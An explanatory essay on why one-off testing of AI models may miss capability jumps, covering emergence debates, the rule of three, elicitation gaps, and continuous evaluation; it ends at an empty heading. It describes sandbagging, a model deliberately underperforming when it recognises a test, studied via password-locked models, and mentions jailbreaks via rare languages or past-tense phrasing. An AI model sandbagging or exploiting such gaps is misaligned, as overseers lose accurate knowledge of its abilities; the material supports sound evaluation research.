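# Unexpected capability jumps in AI models and the choice between one-off and continuous evaluation

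## What a model evaluation can establish

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests that its developer or an outside body runs to find out what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers rely on these tests to decide whether to release a model and how strongly to safeguard it. However, large models sometimes have abilities that nobody trained them for or predicted, including "emergent" abilities, which smaller models of the same kind lack. A capability jump is a gain far larger than people expected from earlier models. If nobody notices the jump, a model that can break into computer systems may reach the public with safeguards meant for a model without that ability. Whether one round of testing before release can support a lasting judgement of safety depends on what a test result is evidence of.

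### How a large model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of such a model into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The network's task is typically to predict the next word, and when it is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error less likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, partly with chosen examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They usually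 alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specifications. During training they save snapshots, which are copies of the weights at one point, and two snapshots of the "same" model can differ in what they can do.

Most users never interact with a model on its own. Developers add a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task), filters and a user interface. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other components. Changes continue after release through further fine-tuning and connections to new data sources, so one product name may cover many versions.

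The developers of a large model choose the data, the network design, the training objective and the amount of computing, and the training process finds whatever internal patterns serve the objective. Unlike a programmer who specifies every rule a tax calculator follows, they do not write in the model's abilities. Many skills help with predicting text, and the developers' choices do not specify which of them a given training run will produce. Researchers also cannot yet reliably trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so developers have to discover the model's abilities by testing it rather than by inspecting its weights.

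### Capability and propensity

Testers look for a model's capabilities and its propensities. Capabilities are what the model can do when it is prompted well and given suitable tools and enough computing time. Propensities are what it tends to do in a given setting without being told to.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat the scaffold and the method of sampling answers as background conditions, so a model can fail under one set of conditions and succeed under another without any change in its capability. On their account, a tester has to decide before testing which tasks count as occasions for showing the ability and what counts as success on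 each.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) showed that propensities need a different kind of measurement from capabilities. A standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this formula, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure, so the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band in which success is likely. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15), but a model that can do the arithmetic may still miss it by being too reckless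 or too cautious.

Researchers shifted the propensities of models from six families in both directions and estimated the size of the shift. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The experiments covered fairly harmless tendencies: a preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and a willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. It is not yet known how well the method would work for a tendency such as deceiving an overseer. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides more scales for measuring propensities.

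Neither of the two kinds of result can replace the other in a decision about release. A test may show that a model can write working attack code without showing whether it would ever do so unasked. Months of harmless conversation reveal little about what the model could do for a user who tried to misuse it.

### Passing and failing a test

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed on that attempt, with those prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Its main example is a computer security test, CyberSecEval 2, that at first understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. The model initially exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors known as buffer overflows. A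 team using a new scaffold, Project Naptime, then got the same model to exploit 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Passing one test does not establish a general capacity, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, any more than failing one disproves it. Models can sometimes reach the right option in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases. If the examiners show him only Yuan vases, his success supports his claim only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A pass proves only that the model did this task under these conditions. That is enough if the task is itself the dangerous act, such as breaking into a realistic test network. If the task is a quiz about network security, evaluators need a separate argument that a model that passes could also carry out a break-in.

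Failure to elicit a dangerous ability can be useful evidence that a model lacks it, if the testers know how reliable their method is. To measure this, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and record how often the procedure elicits it. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the false-alarm rate is 85% instead, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. This assumes that the new model responds to testing as the reference model does. The comparison is invalid if the new model recognises the test and holds back.

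Barnett and Thiergart also acknowledge that evaluations face a lower standard when the concern is misuse by people. Testers then need only be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, which is possible in principle but very hard once attackers have the model's weights. Failing to elicit an ability therefore never proves that it is absent, but a demanding and well-calibrated search can show that it is unlikely to be present.

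### One-off certification and continuous evaluation

A one-off certification is a judgement that an assessor makes once, about one version of a system, and that others rely on with no set end date. Continuous evaluation is repeated testing and monitoring during training, internal use and release, with the power to revise the first judgement. The definition includes this power because a developer could monitor a model for years and never act on the findings.

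*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year of testing, describes an independent evaluation as a picture of a particular system and judges the science too young to certify any system as safe. A lasting certificate depends on the assumptions that the system stays the same, that the test brings out what the system can do, and that real use resembles the test.

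Systems do not stay the same for long. The institute's staff listed changes that could justify a new test, including web search or other new tools, fine-tuning for a specialized field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). They also listed developments outside the developer's control, such as a new third-party agent framework, which may let users get more out of a model whose weights haven't changed. Repeating the old test may not reveal a change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

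Whether a test reveals what a system can do depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. The institute's staff used all of these methods and still thought they had a long way to go before they could claim to be close to what a well-motivated actor might achieve. They were also short of time. They considered doing most of their testing on an earlier "proxy" version of a model, but left open how similar it would have to be to the released version.

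Kaur measured how closely tests resemble real use by comparing the prompts in two common safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The benchmarks imitate people with bad intentions, so they may resemble real attacks more closely, but no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist to check this.

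### The rule of three

Suppose that all three assumptions hold. Chance still limits what a clean result can support, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a single trial, where a failure is whatever the testers are looking for, such as a harmful answer. The probability that it passes one trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a run would occur only 5% of the time:

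(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as valid for more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that did not occur in a trial.

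For an AI system that has passed 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The expected number of failures in service is the failure rate times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this conversion to language models. At a rate of 0.1%, a million uses would bring an average of 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. The 0.1% limit means only that a system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 trials less than one time in twenty.

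| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Sets of this size are large enough to detect common failures. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 trials give a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one prompt in 10,000, the same chance requires nearly 30,000 trials. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 will pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that for rare and catastrophic harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

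The same arithmetic applies to abilities if we count successes instead of failures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses it to decide when a model cannot solve a problem. Even if a model fails all 128 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. So 128 failures in the laboratory offer little protection against an attacker who can retry easily and needs to succeed only once.

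Very small samples are the most misleading. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which each model answered each prompt three times, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. The approximation 3/n doesn't work when n = 3, but the exact equation allows a failure rate of up to 63% for any one of those apparently safe pairs.

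The trials must also be independent, and they seldom are. Test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that handles one prompt will probably handle others from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial.

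If the trials do not resemble real use, the calculated limit applies only to requests like those in the test. For example, a model might give harmful answers to one in ten requests in some less common language. The test contains no such requests, but 5% of real requests are in that language. The model passes 3,000 trials and the rule gives a limit of 0.1%, yet the actual failure rate is at least 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million uses. More trials of the same kind would give a tighter limit on the failure rate in the test, but not in real use. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in use. The example is realistic, since users have got past safeguards by writing in languages that were rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Attackers look for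 such gaps, so their requests do not resemble a random sample from the test set.

One remedy is to sample real use, which is mostly possible only after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue for auditing systems this way throughout their life, with running estimates of the risk that a system has broken a stated limit. They acknowledge that the mix of requests shifts as people find new uses, and that the correct answer to a real request may arrive late or never, so the auditor cannot always tell a pass from a failure.

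## Abilities that appeared as models grew, 2020–2025

Developers can predict some things about a larger model before they train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing, data and parameters (weights). But its success at a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers, can stay near zero through several increases in size and then rise sharply. The paper compares this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

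If such gains are real, a developer cannot use tests on the last model to work out what to look for in the next one. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these gains are real and how many result from the scoring method.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a p of 0.9 gives 0.11. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the average loss falls in a regular way with the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A common form of the law for model size is

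L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to measurements. If α were 0.1, a tenfold increase in size would remove about a fifth of the loss above L∞. Ganguli and colleagues liken size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since too little of one limits the gain from the others. When all three are in proportion, the measured losses stay close to the law over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore calculate how far a given amount of spending will lower the loss, which makes very large training runs a safer investment. However, the developer can't use this calculation to predict which tasks the finished model will be able to do.

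OpenAI popularised few-shot prompting with GPT-3 (2020). The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model's weights do not change. This let researchers try one model on many tasks for which it had no special training. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version reached 8% and the full 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues also cite a smaller effect in Google models, whose share of correct computer programs rose from 6% to 13% when their size doubled.

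These curves have few points. There was no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the addition results show a large gain somewhere in that thirteenfold range but not how steep it was.

A task that nobody has thought to test has no performance curve. The makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to enter a prompt that reveals them.

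### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined emergent abilities in the way that most later work does. An ability is emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it. The paper collects examples from several model families.

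| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
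| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. The fifth row covers the technique of asking a model to write out intermediate steps, which gave no benefit until the model was large enough. Training on written instructions made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones.

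The researchers also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collaboratively written collection of tests. They labelled 67 as emergent, 42 of which emerged only with PaLM. No model did better than chance on dozens of others, including a Python programming challenge, and the researchers named these as the best candidates for future emergence. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that emerged, so the list gave testers little help in working out where to look for the next sudden gain. Arithmetic, the source of the first famous examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

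A lack of improvement as models grow can mislead experts. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when its prompt included one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that major change of design.

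Abilities depended on more than model size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks at which the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models failed, perhaps because it had better training data. The scale at which an ability first appears therefore varies between models. A rule that required tests only above a certain size would miss a smaller model that gained the same abilities through better training.

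### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the effect. They compared accuracy with the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. In all six, the loss improved with scale even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance, so these models were getting closer to the right answers without yet producing them.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this suspicion into a general objection. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an L-token answer fully right with probability p^L. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of a correct five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%. A tester who counts only perfect answers sees a jump, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily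 from 2.5 to 0.5.

Multiple-choice scoring can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. A model earns a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so a small shift in probabilities can change its score on a question from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case with a hidden score, z = a log s + b, that grows smoothly with scale s. The test reports 1 when z exceeds a pass mark τ and 0 otherwise, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though z has no jump.

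Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy appeared to jump when the answers were four or five tokens long. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer), the improvement looked smooth. They then generated more test questions, because a test with 100 questions cannot detect a success rate of one in a thousand. With enough questions, even the smaller models did better than chance.

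On BIG-Bench, signs of emergence appeared under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent. The LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when measured with the Brier score, which is based on how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

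In their last test, the researchers deliberately produced "emergence" in image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

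These experiments prove that scoring alone can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence that it created all the reported ones. The researchers had four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so their data could not rule out a steep rise between those two sizes. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open that large language models may have others.

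In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question the choice of alternative metrics. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, it is off by 7,000, yet token edit distance counts one small error. They also note that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They consider the threshold for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent too strict, because it required the total gain to be 100 times the typical gain between neighbouring models. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the ratio would be only 8.5.

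Some of the counterexamples are weaker. Wei and colleagues found that jumps on three text-generation tasks still appeared under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. But Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which those two metrics responded sharply to small changes in the error rate, so a jump in BLEU is poor evidence against their explanation.

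### Jumps under smoother metrics

Stronger replies came from researchers who trained their own models and could test them at many points. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested snapshots throughout training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad examinations and two sets of mathematical word problems), all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, so the researchers proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size.

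They repeated the analysis of the two examinations with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they showed why this need not be progress. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one 25% gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. A confidently wrong model scores worse than 0.75 and can improve to that level by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth gains under the same metric could have the same explanation.

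Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a leap, because scores rose gradually after the threshold. The flat part of the curve gives forecasters no hint of when the rise will begin. The threshold loss of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so it can't be compared directly between companies. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models with the same average prediction error had very different abilities on data that differed from their training data.

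*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offered an explanation that both camps had missed, random variation between training runs. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Studies of scale usually train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the seed, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once success became more likely than failure. A curve with one run per size could therefore look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds used.

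The two groups remained under a continuous metric based on the worst token in each answer. So the odds of success changed gradually, but any single model had either learned the method or not. No model with only one layer learned it, however wide the researchers made the model. Among models with more layers, some small ones succeeded well before most models of their size did.

Training a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so the researchers used a substitute for real language models. They reset the last part of a half-billion-parameter model to new random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs again split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All 80 runs of a model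 three times the size did about as well as guessing or better. Much of this split concerns answer format more than knowledge, and nobody has shown how often the largest models divide in this way. If they do, two training runs with the same recipe could produce models with different abilities, and testing one would be a poor guide to the other.

The survey by Berti and colleagues also includes evidence for and against sudden jumps. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but above that share it learned them. The transition also appeared in the loss, so a pass mark cannot have created it. Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed results from more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks and found no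 sharp transition on any of them. However, their method pools models with different designs and data, so jumps that occur at different sizes in different families would look like a gradual rise when combined.

Whether an ability appears can also depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks without solved examples in the prompt, and only two tasks still showed emergence. They concluded that most "emergent" abilities came from learning from the examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion holds for later models, which are far more capable. Even so, a flat performance curve may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

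### What is agreed and what is not

Researchers now broadly accept that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, adds that metric choice does not explain them all. Sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a case where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. Researchers also agree that a claim of emergence is more convincing if it survives a change of metric and prompt.

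It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal workings. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a curve of test scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent, and they want researchers to identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities in the best-known list. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, because a network is a complex system whose abilities arise from the interaction of many simple parts, as in physics or biology.

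Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that a harmful ability matters whether or not it fits the definition of "emergent". A safety tester therefore doesn't need to settle that definition, but does need to know whether there will be warning before the ability appears.

### A task with 32 steps

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) covered the Schaeffer paper in an article with the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". A simple calculation can show how reassuring the metric objection is.

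In 2026, testers gave AI models a simulated attack on a computer network that took 32 steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password and moving to another machine. Every step must succeed for the attack to work. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 therefore raises the chance of a successful attack from 3.4% to 52.4%.

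| Reliability per step | Steps that succeed if tried separately (average of 32) | Steps completed before the first failure (average) | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.6 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.94 | 30.1 | 13.5 | 13.8% |
| 0.96 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 27.1% |
| 0.98 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 72.5% |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the number of successful steps rises by only 9%, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises fifteenfold. The same gain earlier, from 0.82 to 0.90, would have raised that chance by only about three percentage points.

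The metric objection is correct about this model. The reliability of its steps improves gradually, so a tester who measured it could see the danger coming. The third column would also give a warning, because the model gets further into the attack with each improvement. Several forecasting methods since 2023 rely on such finer measures.

However, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. An attacker who needs all 32 steps to reach a database gets no data from it by completing 31. Changing the metric gives testers better warning, but what an attacker can complete still changes just as abruptly.

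A small test of the whole attack would not give that warning either. If each independent attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail about 70% of the time, but an attacker who makes 20 has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is not literally true, and real attacks would depart from it in several ways. If some attempts go well throughout and others go badly from the start, overall success with per-step reliability of 0.90 is higher than 3.4% and rises more gradually as reliability improves. If a model can detect a failed step and retry it, one independent second try per step raises reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 and the chance of a complete attack from 3% to 72%, without any change in the weights.

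Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model performs 31 of them with a reliability of 0.98 and cannot do the remaining one. Its average reliability is 0.95, but the attack always fails. If the next model performs the missing step as reliably as the others, the average rises only to 0.98, but the chance of a complete attack rises from zero to 52%. To predict this jump, a tester would have to know which step was missing, and the threshold and seed experiments suggest that a model can acquire such a skill with little warning.

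## How test methods change the measured ability, 2022–2026

A model can do far more with a new scaffold even if its weights stay the same, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo. Step-by-step prompts, repeated attempts and longer runs can also raise a model's performance after its developer has tested it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could have done with better use of methods like these.

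### Getting more from a trained model

The easiest method is to ask the model to reason step by step. Each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on the intermediate results it has written out.

Tools make up for things a network does badly, such as long arithmetic. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. A scaffold is software that can turn a model into an agent. It gives parts of a task to copies of the model, saves notes between steps and returns error messages so that the model can correct its mistakes.

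Repeated sampling means generating many answers and choosing one. Even a model that seldom solves a problem will probably produce a correct answer in enough attempts, but someone has to recognise it. A majority vote fails if the most common answer is wrong, so developers often train a second model, a verifier, to rate the answers. For code, they can run each program to check it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

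These methods help with different tasks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic attempt to put them on one scale. They asked how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They calculate this "compute-equivalent gain" in four steps:

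1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computing C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer. On the tests where Toolformer with its tools beat GPT-3, the tools therefore improved results more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

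| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Five tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
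| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000, which many companies and some criminals could afford. Methods can also be combined. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests, and adding a majority vote raised it to more than 2,000 on two of the tests.

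Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers instead of running their own experiments. They often knew only that a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one, so most of their figures are lower limits. They have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good all round as one trained with 20 times the computing, because an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Since step-by-step reasoning helps only models that are large enough, a prompt that didn't improve the last model may improve the next.

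### Abilities hidden on purpose

A positive control for elicitation has to be a model with a known ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiments, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

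Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

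Examples from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it received. On a task that required explaining errors in code, even good reference answers left the model well below its full ability. Only training on answers in the style the model had originally learned closed the gap, and a real tester would not have those answers.

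The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognise a correct answer but can't write one. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the ability in programming but much less in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that got so few mathematics problems right that there were few correct answers to reward. If a model gives a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, a run of this size, with 32,000 attempts, has a 96% chance of producing at least one. If it does so once in a million attempts, the chance is 3%.

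When a model does worse than expected in a test, these results suggest training it briefly on a handful of examples and testing it again. A large improvement is good evidence that the model already had the ability, because a handful of examples is too little to teach a difficult skill from scratch. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the examples may have been poor, or correct answers too rare for reinforcement learning to find. The method is least reliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude to test it for dangerous abilities, and that their own results with weak examples make such a test less reassuring.

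The worry behind the experiment is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, for example because it recognises that it is being tested. A password is a much simpler lock than a model's own judgement about when to hold back, and the locked models did nothing to resist fine-tuning. When the researchers trained very small models with the lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. Fine-tuning is therefore a strong test against a superficial lock, but it has not been shown to work against a model that is trying to hide an ability.

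### Larger token budgets

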